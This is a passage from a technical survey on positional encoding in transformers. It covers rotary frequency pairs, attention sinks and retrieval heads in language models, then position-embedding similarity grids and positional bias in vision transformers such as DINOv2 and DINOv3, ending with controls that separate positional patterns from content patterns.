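The frequency bound doesn't help distinguish the two readings, since content-matching pairs should also be slow. The angle bound is more informative because it allows only about a third of all possible angles, and the idea that slow pairs carry meaning doesn't explain why most outliers would fall in that range.

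In one Phi-1 head, the slow pair 12 contributes about −35 to the unscaled score at distance 0, and its contribution becomes more negative farther away. Removing it raises the scores of the nearest 50 tokens by nearly the same amount, so their relative attention weights barely change. At longer distances, the faster pairs realign and would draw attention to irrelevant tokens, as in the false diagonals that Du and colleagues found, but the slow pair keeps these tokens' scores low.

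The same pair also determines the head's attention sinks. Jonasson's example has more than 800 tokens, and the end-of-text marker and the first line break are the only ones whose keys have a positive dot product with the average query in pair 12.

The apostrophe head works this way. If the numbers for Gemma's pair 119 are in the order in which the model's code rotates them, the angle from an ordinary query to an ordinary key is 233 degrees, which is above Jonasson's lower bound of 228 degrees for this pair over Gemma's context of 8,192 tokens. The contribution of ordinary tokens starts at −85.5, falls to −141 at a distance of about 4,500 tokens and ends at −102, while the start marker's contribution stays positive throughout. Barbero and colleagues' example of a semantic channel is therefore also a rotary offset feature.

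A second interpretation of the angle bound favours the sink explanation. When $\varphi$ equals $\pi + \theta L/2$, the rotation over the context is centred on the point where query and key point in opposite directions, so the pair suppresses ordinary tokens as strongly as possible on average. A pair that existed only to make a sink stand out should have an angle close to this value, either slightly above or below it. Many of the outliers that miss Jonasson's bound miss it by less than 0.1 radians. Allowing for that margin raises the share of outliers that meet the bound from 79% to 94% in Llama-2-7B, and from 68% to 94% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

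### A gradient explanation

Gu and colleagues propose an explanation of how the large values arise, not what they do. In their account, each frequency corresponds to a fixed diagonal of the logit matrix. If one diagonal helps the model's predictions early in training, the weights for its frequency receive larger gradients and grow, while those for other frequencies stay undertrained. Encodings that add position vectors would not have this imbalance. Gu and colleagues give the explanation in a few paragraphs of an appendix, where they say that these values are not the paper's focus, and they don't measure gradients by frequency.

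The correspondence between frequencies and diagonals is doubtful, because every pair contributes a cosine to every diagonal. A head that learns to favour a single diagonal needs fast pairs, because slow ones can't separate that diagonal from its neighbours. The proposal could therefore explain why some weights grow faster than others, but it predicts large values in the wrong place.

A different version of the argument does favour slow pairs. In any one pair, the gradient of the logit with respect to the key is the query, rotated according to the offset. If a head has to match the same content at many distances, these rotated queries point in all directions and mostly cancel in a fast pair, but they point almost the same way and add up in a slow one. This agrees with Chiang and Yogatama's reasoning about unpredictable distances, and it would make rotary encoding responsible for the location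 of the bands even if the bands' function is to match content.

### Stopping the rotation

If slow pairs match content, their rotation should be unnecessary and may do harm. Barbero and colleagues proved that a head with a single frequency, however slow, can't reliably attend to a chosen token in a long enough text, because the rotation eventually turns a match into a mismatch. They therefore tested a variant called *p*-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction $p$ of the pairs and keeps the rest in the dot product without rotating them.

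They trained versions of Gemma 2B from scratch for 10,000 steps on sequences of 8,192 tokens, using either Wikipedia or FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. The table gives each version's perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better.

| Pairs that rotate | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| All, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
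| Fastest 75% | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Slowest 75% | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Fastest 25% | 4.530 | 6.511 |

Leaving the slowest quarter unrotated gave the lowest perplexity on both datasets, but it beat ordinary rotary encoding by only 0.02 on Wikipedia and less than 0.001 on FlanV2. Differences this small could be due to chance. On Wikipedia, even leaving the fastest quarter unrotated gave a slightly lower perplexity than ordinary encoding. It is therefore safer to conclude that the model did not need the slow rotations than that removing them helped.

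Over 8,192 tokens, a pair can be a rotary offset feature only if its frequency is below 0.00077. The unrotated quarter includes every frequency below 0.001, so this model has no such features, and it did no worse without them. An unrotated pair can still match content or pick out a sink, but it can't suppress distant tokens more than near ones. A model trained with rotating slow pairs may still depend on that suppression, and tests at longer context lengths could give different results.

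### Removing slow dimensions from retrieval heads

In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) removed dimensions from already trained models to study retrieval heads, which copy information from far back in the text. He hid a sentence containing a random five-character passphrase in a long passage from old books and asked the model for the passphrase. He counted a head as a retrieval head if its strongest attention fell on the hidden sentence often enough.

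He then set the slowest-rotating dimensions to zero in the 30 strongest of about 84 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B, using texts of 4,096 tokens. As a control, he did the same with randomly chosen dimensions.

| Dimensions removed per head, out of 128 | Recall without the slowest | Recall without random ones |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
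| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

Removing the 16 fastest dimensions had no effect, and neither did removing the 16 slowest from other heads in the same layers. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 0.9%. Qwen2.5-7B was more sensitive. Removing 16 slow dimensions cut its recall to 0.31 and raised its perplexity by 10%, so in that model those dimensions also matter for text in general.

The effect had the same direction in all five models in which Bayram altered half of the retrieval heads. In Mistral-7B, the control, which removed slow dimensions from the other heads, at first also reduced recall to zero. When he identified the retrieval heads by a stricter test, recall in the control returned to 1.00 and the effect on the retrieval heads became total. That rerun used a single random seed.

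Bayram attributes the result to information about long-range position, but the rotation angles fit content matching better. OLMo-2 has a base of 500,000, so the 16 slowest pairs in a head turn by less than 13 degrees over 4,096 tokens. They can distinguish near from far only weakly, but they can compare a query with a key in almost the same way wherever the passphrase is. Setting a pair to zero removes both its content match and its rotation, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Stopping only the rotation in these heads would separate them.

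*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) also relies on this property. It uses the slow pairs of retrieval heads as a short summary for selecting relevant tokens, which avoids computing the full score for every token.

### Why a large norm is not evidence of use

A pair's contribution to a logit depends on the angle between its query and key as well as on their lengths, so two long vectors at right angles contribute nothing. Even a large contribution has no effect on attention if it is the same for every key, as with Phi-1's pair 12 at short range. The norm of a query row alone is an even worse guide to a pair's effect on attention, because doubling the pair's query weights and halving its key weights leaves every logit unchanged.

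Bayram tested this in OLMo-2. Removing the 16 dimensions with the largest query rows from each of the 30 retrieval heads left recall at 1.00, while removing the 16 slowest lowered it to 0.885. He didn't report the comparison at 32 dimensions, where removing the slowest has a large effect, so the evidence against norms is weaker than the evidence for frequency. Norms also didn't consistently distinguish retrieval heads from other heads. On average, retrieval heads had larger query rows in OLMo-2 and smaller ones in Qwen2.5, with no significant difference in two Llama models.

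This seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' finding that replacing the largest entries destroyed passkey retrieval. But they altered queries and keys throughout the model and chose entries by activation size, whereas Bayram altered 30 heads and chose rows by their weights. If many of the largest entries select attention sinks, as in the examples from Gemma and Phi-1, replacing them everywhere could disable the sinks and damage the whole model.

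A measure that takes both weight matrices into account avoids the scaling problem. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, defines

$$\rho = \text{average over } \Delta \text{ of } \frac{\lVert W_Q^\top (R_\Delta - I)\, W_K\rVert^2}{\lVert W_Q^\top W_K\rVert^2}, \qquad \Delta = 1, 2, 4, 8, \dots$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator measures how far rotation changes the match between two vectors, and the rotations and scalings that leave the logits alone also leave $\rho$ alone. If $\rho$ is 0, position can't affect the head's logits at any of the sampled offsets, whatever the input.

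Bento compared $\rho$ with how strongly each head behaves as an induction head, the content-matching half of an induction circuit. In four rotary models without query and key biases, the rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74, and the ten strongest induction heads in each model all fell in the lowest 7% to 30% of heads by $\rho$, depending on the model. Heads that match content tend to have weights that rotation hardly affects. But $\rho$ measures only what a head's weights allow, so a head with a high value may still ignore position on a given text.

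## Position-embedding similarity grids and attention maps in vision transformers

A vision transformer receives the patches of an image as a single sequence, even though each patch has both a row and a column, unlike a word in a text, which has only its place in the sequence. Attention maps of image models therefore contain stripes that come from flattening the image into a sequence. Researchers also plot these models' position vectors as a grid of small pictures, which is easy to mistake for a set of attention maps.

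### From an image to a sequence of patches

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* and kept it as close as they could to the text model of Vaswani and colleagues. The model divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, a patch holds 768 numbers, which a trained matrix turns into a token vector. The model takes the 196 patches in raster order, left to right along each row from top to bottom. It places a class token before them, a trained vector that belongs to no part of the image, and uses that token's final state to classify the image.

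Each token then receives a learned position vector, as in BERT, so the table has 197 rows. The model has to learn the image layout from its training data, including that patch 14 lies directly below patch 0.

### Reading the similarity grid

Dosovitskiy and colleagues examined the learned table of position vectors by computing the cosine similarity between each patch's vector and all the others. (Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, so it runs from −1 to 1.) They plotted each patch's similarities as a small heatmap in the shape of the image. Their published grid comes from a model with 32-pixel patches, so it has 7 by 7 heatmaps of 7 by 7 cells each. It contains the same kind of numbers as the positions-by-positions matrices that Wang and Chen drew for language models, with each row folded into a square.

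Each tile has a bright spot at its own patch's place, and the spot fades with distance. A fainter cross runs through it, because patches in the same row or column also have similar vectors. A simple model accounts for the cross. Suppose the vector of the patch in row $r$ and column $c$ is a sum $u_r + v_c$, where all the row vectors $u$ and column vectors $v$ have length 1 and every $u$ is at right angles to every $v$. The similarity of two patches is then

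$$\tfrac12\,(u_r\cdot u_{r'} + v_c\cdot v_{c'})$$

If the vectors for different rows are unrelated, and the same is true of columns, the tile shows a cross, with a similarity of 1 at the patch's own position, 0.5 along the rest of its row and column, and 0 elsewhere. If neighbouring rows and columns have similar vectors, the cross widens and its centre becomes a soft blob. A table that encoded only the straight-line distance between patches would produce a round spot instead of a cross.

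Dosovitskiy and colleagues also sometimes saw a wave pattern on larger grids. The explanation for the waves in GPT-2's table would apply here too, with the waves running along rows and columns.

One alternative tested in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* builds in the cross pattern by giving each row and each column its own trained vector and joining the two. With a simple classifier fitted to five labelled images per class, accuracy was 64.2% for the plain table, 64.0% for the row-and-column version and 61.4% with no positional encoding. The paper's explanation is that designing in the layout brings no gain because the model learns it without help. But a model with no positional encoding, which treats the image as an unordered bag of patches, loses less than three points. A tidy grid therefore shows that the table contains the layout of the image, but not that the model's answers depend much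 on it.

A position-embedding similarity grid is computed only from the position embeddings, so it is the same for every image. A bright cell means that two position embeddings are similar, which doesn't show that one patch attends to the other.

### What the drawing adds

The brightest cell of each tile carries no information because every vector has a similarity of 1 with itself, so even an untrained table has a bright spot in the right place in every tile. Only the cells around that spot show whether the model has learned anything. In an untrained table with 768 random entries per vector, all the other cells would typically lie within about 0.04 of zero.

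Centring, which means subtracting the average position vector from every position vector, can change the grid a great deal. If all the vectors share a component that is as long as each vector's own part, two otherwise unrelated patches have a similarity of 0.5 and the whole grid looks bright. Centring removes this brightness, but it also makes the vectors sum to zero. The dot products in each tile then sum to zero too, so a bright area around the patch forces darker areas elsewhere. Negative values far from a patch are therefore not evidence that training pushed distant positions apart.

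The colour scale also affects which patterns are visible in a similarity grid. *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (Jelassi, Sander and Li, 2022) compares grids from before and after training on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The values were rescaled to between −1 and 1, and a threshold of 0.55 was applied. The trained grid shows compact patches of similarity, but a threshold that high can hide a faint cross or wave.

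Interpolation can add smoothness that training didn't produce. A model trained on 224-pixel images has no position vectors for the 24 by 24 patches of a 384-pixel image, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues compute them by interpolating between the old ones. A vector halfway between two unrelated vectors of equal length has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each, so even a table of random vectors would look smooth after interpolation. The similarity grid should therefore be computed from the table before resizing. Plotting software that blends neighbouring cells also makes the grid look smoother.

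Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the details of the pattern vary with training settings, so a difference between two models' grids is weak evidence that the models process images differently.

### Stripes that come from unrolling the image

Leaving the class token aside, the patch in row $r$ and column $c$ of a 14 by 14 grid has index $14r + c$. Its left and right neighbours are 1 place away in the sequence, but its neighbours above and below are 14 places away.

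A head might attend to the patches immediately left and right of the query, the two nearest above it and the two nearest below it. For the patch in row 5 and column 3, which has index 73, the bright keys are 72 and 74 in the same row, 45 and 59 above, and 87 and 101 below. Over all queries, these keys form stripes at offsets 1, 14 and 28 on both sides of the main diagonal. The head attends only to nearby patches, but its map appears to show a relation that repeats every 14 tokens. In a language model, such stripes could be the side bands of a sinusoidal encoding or the false diagonals of a rotary head with few active pairs.

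Gaps in the stripe at offset 1 distinguish the two cases. This diagonal has 195 cells, and in 13 of them the query is the first patch of a row and the key is the last patch of the row above, at the opposite edge of the image. A local head gives these cells almost no attention, so the stripe breaks after every 14th token. A side band of a one-dimensional encoding has no such breaks. The stripes at offsets 14 and 28 are unbroken in both cases, because moving straight up or down never crosses a side edge of the image.

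The gaps also mean that, even when the head responds only to the key's position relative to the query, the map is Toeplitz only within each of its 14 by 14 blocks, not as a whole. An offset of 1 can mean "one to the left" or "one up and thirteen to the right", and the head treats them differently. A measurement designed for text, such as averaging attention along each diagonal, mixes the two displacements.

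The class token adds a row at the top of the map and a column at the left, which raises every patch's index by one. The stripes keep their offsets because the query and key indices both shift, but the breaks come one place later. Some models put more tokens before the patches. One version of DINOv2, an image model trained on unlabelled pictures, has four "register" tokens for intermediate results, so its patch indices shift by five, including the shift from the class token. DINOv2 uses 14-pixel patches, so a 224-pixel image gives a 16 by 16 grid, with stripes at offsets 16 and 32.

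Folding removes the false periodicity. One takes a single row of the map, drops the entries for the extra tokens, and arranges the rest in the shape of the image:

```
query = 1 + 14*5 + 3            # class token first, then row 5, column 3
tile = attention[query, 1:].reshape(14, 14)
```

The local head's stripes become a plus sign around the query, three patches wide and five high. Dropping the last entry instead of the first would also leave 196 numbers, but would shift the picture one patch to the right and wrap the end of each row onto the next.

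Folding shows where a head attends but not why. Dosovitskiy and colleagues summarized heads by their attention distance, which is the distance between the query and the other patches, weighted by attention and averaged over 128 images. In the early layers, some heads attended only to patches near the query, while others attended to most of the image. In the second half of the network, most heads attended widely. A head that spread its attention evenly over a 224-pixel image would have an attention distance of about 117 pixels, so a large distance can mean that a head is barely selective. A short distance is also ambiguous, because neighbouring patches often show the same object or surface, and a head that matches patches by colour will therefore seem local in most photographs.

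### The grid comes from the training images

Jelassi and colleagues showed where the layout in the table comes from by scrambling the 32-by-32-pixel images in CIFAR-100. They divided each image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels and rearranged the blocks in the same order for every image. Convolutional networks, which have local neighbourhoods built in, had trouble learning from the scrambled images, but the vision transformer did as well as it had on the originals. The tiles of its similarity grid looked unstructured at first. When the researchers undid the scrambling, the cells of high similarity came back together around each tile's patch.

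The table had therefore learned which patches vary together across the training images, not which ones were adjacent in the sequence. The similarity grid is computed without an input image, so replacing the image doesn't change it, and by that test its pattern is positional. But the grid is an odd case for the distinction between position and content, because the model learned the pattern from the content of many images.

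The same experiment helps to explain a lopsided similarity grid in *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for models with long inputs. Tay and colleagues trained a transformer to classify 32 by 32 greyscale images, with each pixel as a separate token, 1,024 in all. In the grid, nearby pixels have similar position vectors, but the vectors preserve closeness better along the vertical axis than along the horizontal one.

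The difference must come from the images or from chance in training, not from the unrolling, which keeps horizontal neighbours together and separates vertical ones. Without a causal mask, a transformer with a trained table of position vectors uses the sequence index only to look up a vector, so renumbering the pixels would only renumber the table. The grid comes from one model, which had learned the task poorly. It classified 42% of test images correctly, and adding an encoding of two-dimensional offsets raised this to 62%.

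A grid without structure is also hard to interpret. Jelassi and colleagues trained a one-layer model on patches of random noise, labelled by a rule that combined neighbouring patches. The model learned to apply the rule with few errors, but its similarity grid looked random. They also proved that a transformer can solve a different artificial task almost perfectly even though none of the patches that belong together have the most similar position vectors. The grid compares position vectors directly, whereas the model compares them through its trained weights.

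### Comparing a head with what position predicts

A better reference for a given head includes its query and key weights. For the first layer, one can add the position vector for each place to the average patch vector, apply the layer's normalization, and pass the results through those weights and softmax. This gives the attention map that the head would produce if every patch looked average. Wennberg and Henter did much the same with the average token in ALBERT. Folding the map's rows gives tiles to compare with the head's real attention, averaged over many images and folded in the same way.

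If a head's average attention map matches the position-embedding similarity grid, position is enough to account for the head's average behaviour, but the individual maps may still depend on the image. A head that follows the outline of an object will attend to different patches in each picture, and these maps can average out to a soft blob around the query. Variation between images distinguishes such a head from a positional one, which has nearly the same map each time.

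The head's average and the prediction can disagree in several ways. If the average is local but the prediction is flat, this suggests that the head matches similar-looking patches and that these tend to be close together. If the average is bright in the middle of the image for every query, the cause may be that photographers put their subjects there. If the prediction is sharp but the average is blurred, content often outweighs position.

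The calculation fails beyond the first layer because earlier layers have changed the position vectors. In *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) replaced these vectors with averages across images at each patch position, much as Song and Zhong had done for language models. They ran 5,000 ImageNet photographs through DINOv2 and a supervised model trained on labelled images, then passed the averages at every layer through each head's query-key matrix. Some content survives the averaging, as it did with the plus and equals signs in Song and Zhong's sums. For example, the top row of patches contains a lot of sky, so the averages for those positions include typical image content as well as position.

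In both models, most of the interaction between queries and keys involved content on at least one side. But some heads mainly matched position with position, producing patterns such as left-to-right gradients, top-to-bottom gradients, and waves. The model does compute these patterns, but someone who saw one overlaid on a landscape photograph could easily mistake it for a response to the horizon.

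### How far position alone can go

Jelassi and colleagues also tested what they call positional attention, in which the queries and keys come only from the position vectors and the values come from the patches. The attention map is therefore the same for every image, although the information passed between patches still depends on the image.

A small vision transformer of this kind, trained on ImageNet, classified 68.9% of test images correctly, compared with 71.9% for an ordinary model of the same size. The two kinds of model also performed similarly on three collections of smaller images.

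Fixed attention patterns are thus nearly sufficient for this task at this size, but this doesn't show that ordinary vision transformers rely on them. The positional model could adapt to its restriction throughout training, and measurements by Doshi and colleagues suggest that unrestricted models mostly use content. Still, an attention map that never changes can be useful, as with BERT's diagonal heads.

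### Similarity maps in a model with no table

Many newer vision models have no position table. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, uses a rotary encoding that rotates some pairs of query and key dimensions according to a patch's row and others according to its column. These models have no position vectors to compare, so researchers look for positional information in the features, the vectors the model computes for each patch.

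While building an automatic electron microscope, Zhang, Taha and colleagues (2026, *AutoRASOR*) chose one patch at the edge of the image and one at the centre, measured how similar every other patch was to each, and averaged the results over 45 micrographs. The two averaged maps serve as substitutes for two tiles of a position-embedding similarity grid. In each map, similarity is high around the chosen patch. This pattern strengthens in the later layers, so the microscope uses features from layer 5. Part of the pattern could come from image content, because adjacent areas of a material tend to look alike.

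Comparing patches from different images avoids this problem, since there is no reason to expect the top left of one picture to resemble the top left of another. *INSID3* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison. Its task is to find an object in a new image, given one example image in which someone has marked it. It averages the DINOv3 features of the marked patches and draws a heatmap of the dot product between this average and the features of each patch in the new image.

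The heatmaps highlight the right object, but they also highlight the location the marked object had in the example image. If the example bird was in the upper left, they highlight the upper left of the new picture even when it contains only background. The false matches are strongest in plain areas, where there is little content to outweigh them.

To remove them, Cuttano and colleagues feed the model an image of random noise. Its features form a matrix $F$ with one row per patch. A singular value decomposition finds the directions in which these rows are largest, and the leading $s$ directions become the columns of a matrix $B$. They then replace every feature vector $f$ of a real image with

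$$f - BB^\top f$$

which deletes its component along those directions. The calculation needs one noise image and no training.

They tested the correction on SPair-71k, a collection of image pairs in which people have marked corresponding points, such as the left ears of two cats. The score is the percentage of points that the model places within a set distance of the right spot. The table gives this score before and after the correction, at strict, medium and loose distances.

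| Model | Strict (0.05) | Medium (0.10) | Loose (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 Small | 26.8 → 27.9 | 43.8 → 45.7 | 59.8 → 62.6 |
| DINOv3 Base | 29.2 → 32.3 | 45.0 → 50.0 | 59.8 → 66.4 |
| DINOv3 Large | 32.7 → 33.6 | 50.6 → 52.0 | 66.4 → 68.6 |
| DINOv2 | 34.4 → 34.7 | 50.5 → 50.8 | 66.8 → 67.1 |

The correction helps every DINOv3 model, though the gain doesn't consistently increase or decrease with model size. The Base model is well behind its predecessor, DINOv2, before the correction, which narrows the gap to less than one point at the medium and loose distances.

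The deleted directions probably contain more than position. Cuttano and colleagues use $s = 500$, almost half of the Large model's 1,024 dimensions, whereas Song and Zhong needed only about ten directions for position in language models. A noise image differs from patch to patch, so its features vary with the noise as well as with position. *Lens* (2026), a search tool for satellite pictures, estimates the directions from a constant image, whose patches are identical, so any difference between their features must come from position.

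The choice of images for the correction seems to matter little in practice. On a segmentation test, the score was 54.5 without the correction, 57.6 with one noise image, and 57.7 with several images that included plain black, plain white and smooth gradients. Removing too many directions lowers the score. Cuttano and colleagues keep the original features for grouping patches within one image, where position helps because the parts of an object are usually next to each other.

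### Probing features for position

A linear probe, which is a linear formula fitted to predict some property from a model's features, offers a more direct measurement. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict each patch's horizontal and vertical coordinates. They trained each probe on about 2.5% of the patches in an image, tested it on the rest of that image, and averaged the results over 100 electron micrographs of materials with no preferred direction. They repeated the procedure with photographs of textures and with noise.

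The score is the $R^2$ of the predicted coordinates, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and negative if the probe does worse than always guessing the centre of the image.

| Model | Encoding | Training | Micrographs | Textures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Small | learned | no labels | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| DINOv3 Small+ | rotary | no labels | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Masked autoencoder | learned | no labels | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
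| Vision transformer | learned | labels | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| CLIP | learned | captions | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| EVA02 | rotary | supervised | 0.09 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| SAM | learned | no labels, then outlines | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

In DINOv2, a few of the 384 feature channels vary almost entirely with position, increasing steadily from one side of the image to the other or from the centre outwards, whatever the image shows. A map of such a channel over a satellite photograph would look like a gradual change in terrain.

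A model can score low and still retain position. A micrograph in this test has roughly 2,000 to 3,000 patches, so each probe had fewer than 100 examples to fit 384 coefficients per coordinate. Such a probe succeeds only if position is among the larger sources of variation in the features. When Doshi and colleagues trained probes to identify a patch's place, the probes were still right about 20% of the time in the deepest layers of both the supervised model and DINOv2, compared with 0.5% by chance for a grid of 196 patches.

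Each probe was fitted and tested on the same image, so it might have picked up gradients in that image. Pawlowsky and colleagues therefore tested DINOv2 probes on other images. In this run, the probes scored 0.80 on the original micrograph, 0.59 on a different one and 0.49 on a texture. So a large part of the positional signal, but not all of it, has the same form in every image.

### Is DINOv2 positionally biased?

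DINOv3 is more positional than DINOv2 in both studies, but the two groups differ sharply on how serious DINOv2's bias is. Cuttano and colleagues consider it weak because the false matches are mostly absent from DINOv2's heatmaps and the correction adds only 0.3 points. Pawlowsky and colleagues consider it a serious problem because they can predict a patch's coordinates from its DINOv2 features with an $R^2$ of 0.86.

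Both can be right, because a probe can read a positional signal that is too small to have much effect on a similarity map. Suppose that 1% of a feature vector's squared length encodes position and the other 99% encodes content. Sharing a position then adds only 0.01 to the cosine similarity of two patches from different images, too little to outweigh a match in content. But in a micrograph of uniform material, the content part hardly changes from patch to patch, so the positional part accounts for much of the variation between patches, and a probe can read it easily.

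The choice of images widens the gap. The matching test uses photographs of objects with points marked on recognizable parts, such as ears and wheels, while the probes use images chosen because they have no layout. The false matches in DINOv3 also appear mainly in plain backgrounds, so in both studies position is most visible where the image has the least content.

Whether DINOv2's positional bias matters depends on the use. When Pawlowsky and colleagues grouped the patches of an alloy micrograph by their DINOv2 features, the groups followed position in the image instead of the metal's structure. They chose this example to show the effect, and the grouping was generally good for natural photographs.

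### Encoding or training objective?

One of the two main explanations for the strong bias in DINOv3 is its encoding. DINOv2 adds position once, at the input, while DINOv3 applies it in every layer by rotating queries and keys. Pawlowsky and colleagues probed individual channels layer by layer and found that the channels become less positional with depth in DINOv2 and more positional in DINOv3, as the encodings would suggest.

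Rotary encoding could be responsible even though it makes the score of a given query and key depend only on their offset, because a token with recognizable content at a fixed place can act as a landmark. A patch's score with the landmark depends on the offset between them, and therefore on where the patch is. To test whether a rotary layer can produce absolute coordinates, Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a single attention layer to turn a fixed random input into a map of each token's position. The layer succeeded with learned, sinusoidal and rotary encodings, but failed with no encoding and with ALiBi, which lowers each attention logit in proportion to the distance between the tokens, regardless of direction.

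The other explanation is the training objective. Cuttano and colleagues suspect Gram anchoring, a part of DINOv3's training that keeps the similarities between patches stable so that fine detail doesn't degrade over a long run. They suggest that it may also preserve similarities that are due only to position. They mention the positional encoding as another possible cause but don't test either explanation.

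At least in a broad sense, the training objective affects the probe scores much more than the encoding does. With learned position vectors, $R^2$ on micrographs is 0.79 for the masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches, and 0.07 for a supervised model of the same design and size. With rotary encoding, it is 0.97 for DINOv3 and 0.09 for EVA02. Doshi and colleagues found geometry consistent with this. In DINOv2, the average vectors for the patches keep the shape of a flat sheet through all the layers, while in the supervised model they collapse almost to a line by layer 5.

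SAM, a model for outlining objects, complicates the division because it scores 0.77 despite its supervised training. It started from a masked autoencoder, so its position information could be left over from that stage. It also has to produce an output for every part of the image, whereas the other supervised models produce one for the whole image. Preserving position may therefore depend on whether the task requires information about where each patch is, rather than on whether the training uses labels. Pawlowsky and colleagues say they can't yet explain why training without labels preserves position.

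The comparison also provides little evidence about what caused the differences between DINOv2 and DINOv3, because the encoding, the objective and the amount of data all changed at once. Training DINOv3 with learned position vectors, or without Gram anchoring, would separate the causes.

A retraining experiment shows that the encoding still matters. Pawlowsky and colleagues set DINOv2's position vectors to zero, added ALiBi to every layer and trained the model to reproduce its original features, except for the four most positional channels. They measured ALiBi's distances as if opposite edges of the image were joined, so no patch was closer to an edge than any other. The $R^2$ on micrographs fell from 0.86 to −0.06 for DINOv2, and from 0.97 to −0.31 for DINOv3 after the same treatment. The altered DINOv2 did about as well as the original on standard segmentation tests, but was worse at holding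 large objects together in high-resolution images.

Any retraining might have damaged the positional signal, so they repeated the procedure with a sinusoidal encoding instead of ALiBi. That model learned the bias again from the original features. Blanking the four channels without retraining had lowered the score only from 0.86 to 0.84. A model can apparently keep absolute position in its features only if its encoding can express it, and the training objective then strongly affects how much of it remains in the last layer.

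## Testing a pattern by changing the content or the positions

A head that responds only to content can produce diagonals and stripes if the input is regular, as in the tick-tock example. To distinguish these from positional patterns, researchers change either the content or the positions and see which patterns move.

### Stripes from repeated text

If a block of $L$ random tokens is followed by an exact copy of itself, each token in the second copy matches the token $L$ positions earlier. A duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, therefore produces a straight stripe at offset $L$. An induction head attends to the token after the earlier copy, so its stripe is at offset $L-1$.

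*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists three duplicate-token heads and four induction heads in GPT-2 small. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token, and it must make the model more likely to output the attended token.

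*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) tested GPT-2 small on blocks of 100 random tokens, with each block repeated once. It measured induction at offset 99 and attention to the previous token at offset 1 in the same attention maps. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) describes a similar test of Llama-3-8B with 50 tokens repeated four times, which puts the induction stripes at offsets 49, 99 and 149. About 3% of the heads gave at least 0.3 of their attention to the tokens that induction predicts, and some gave as much as 0.98.

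If someone draws new random tokens but still repeats them after $L$ places, the induction stripe stays where it was. It then seems to pass the test for a positional pattern, even though the head is matching tokens. The layout of the repetitions is part of the content, so the test has to change that as well. The simplest way is to change $L$:

| Head | Stripe when $L = 20$ | Stripe when $L = 30$ |
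|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 20 | 30 |
| Induction | 19 | 29 |
| Previous-token | 1 | 1 |
| Positional, tuned to offset 19 | 19 | 19 |

With $L = 20$ alone, the induction head and the last head in the table look almost the same. The row where the stripe begins doesn't help much in distinguishing them, because a diagonal at offset 19 can't begin before row 20 and the induction stripe begins at row 21.

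A longer input also spreads attention over more keys, which makes stripes fainter. To avoid this, one input can have three copies of a 20-token block and the other two copies of a 30-token block, so that both have 60 tokens. The third copy of the 20-token block adds content stripes at offsets 40 and 39.

### Tables, verse and similar neighbours

Ordinary text contains shorter repeats. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) uses the string "Mr. Dursley, Mrs. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", where the surname is three tokens long. An induction head's attention map shows a short diagonal segment wherever the surname recurs, while a previous-token head's map shows an unbroken line just below the main diagonal.

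Texts with lines of fixed length produce longer stripes. In a table with six tokens per row, a head that matches entries in the same column has stripes at offsets 6, 12, 18 and 24. A wave of frequency 1 in a positional encoding peaks at offsets 6, 13, 19 and 25, which are nearly the same. Adding a one-token column to the table moves the content stripes to 7, 14, 21 and 28 and leaves the positional stripes in place.

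A broad diagonal band can also appear because neighbouring tokens have similar content, as in a paragraph on one topic or a photograph. Joining short passages from unrelated documents breaks a band caused by similar content into square blocks, one for each passage, while a positional band continues across the joins.

A pattern that passes all these tests can still result from the content of the training data. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) reports that the distances between related tokens in the training data shape which rotary frequencies a model uses. A model trained mostly on tables might therefore learn a positional head that attends at a distance of the usual row length, and this head would produce the same stripe on any text.

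### The main controls

| Control | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | positions and length | words, grammar and repetitions |
| Shuffled text | positions and the set of words | word order |
| One repeated token | positions and length | all differences between tokens |
| Average over unrelated texts | positions and the kind of text | whatever differs between texts |
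| Shifted position indices | tokens and offsets | absolute positions |
| Permuted or zeroed position vectors | tokens | the vector each place receives |
| Unrotated rotary pairs | tokens and weights | how those pairs respond to offset |

### Changing the content

Random tokens remove grammar and meaning in one step. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) adds that they also avoid confounds from the normal statistics of text. But a uniform draw from the vocabulary contains many rare tokens that the model hardly saw in training. The test of Llama-3-8B reduced this problem by leaving out the most common 4% and least common 4% of tokens.

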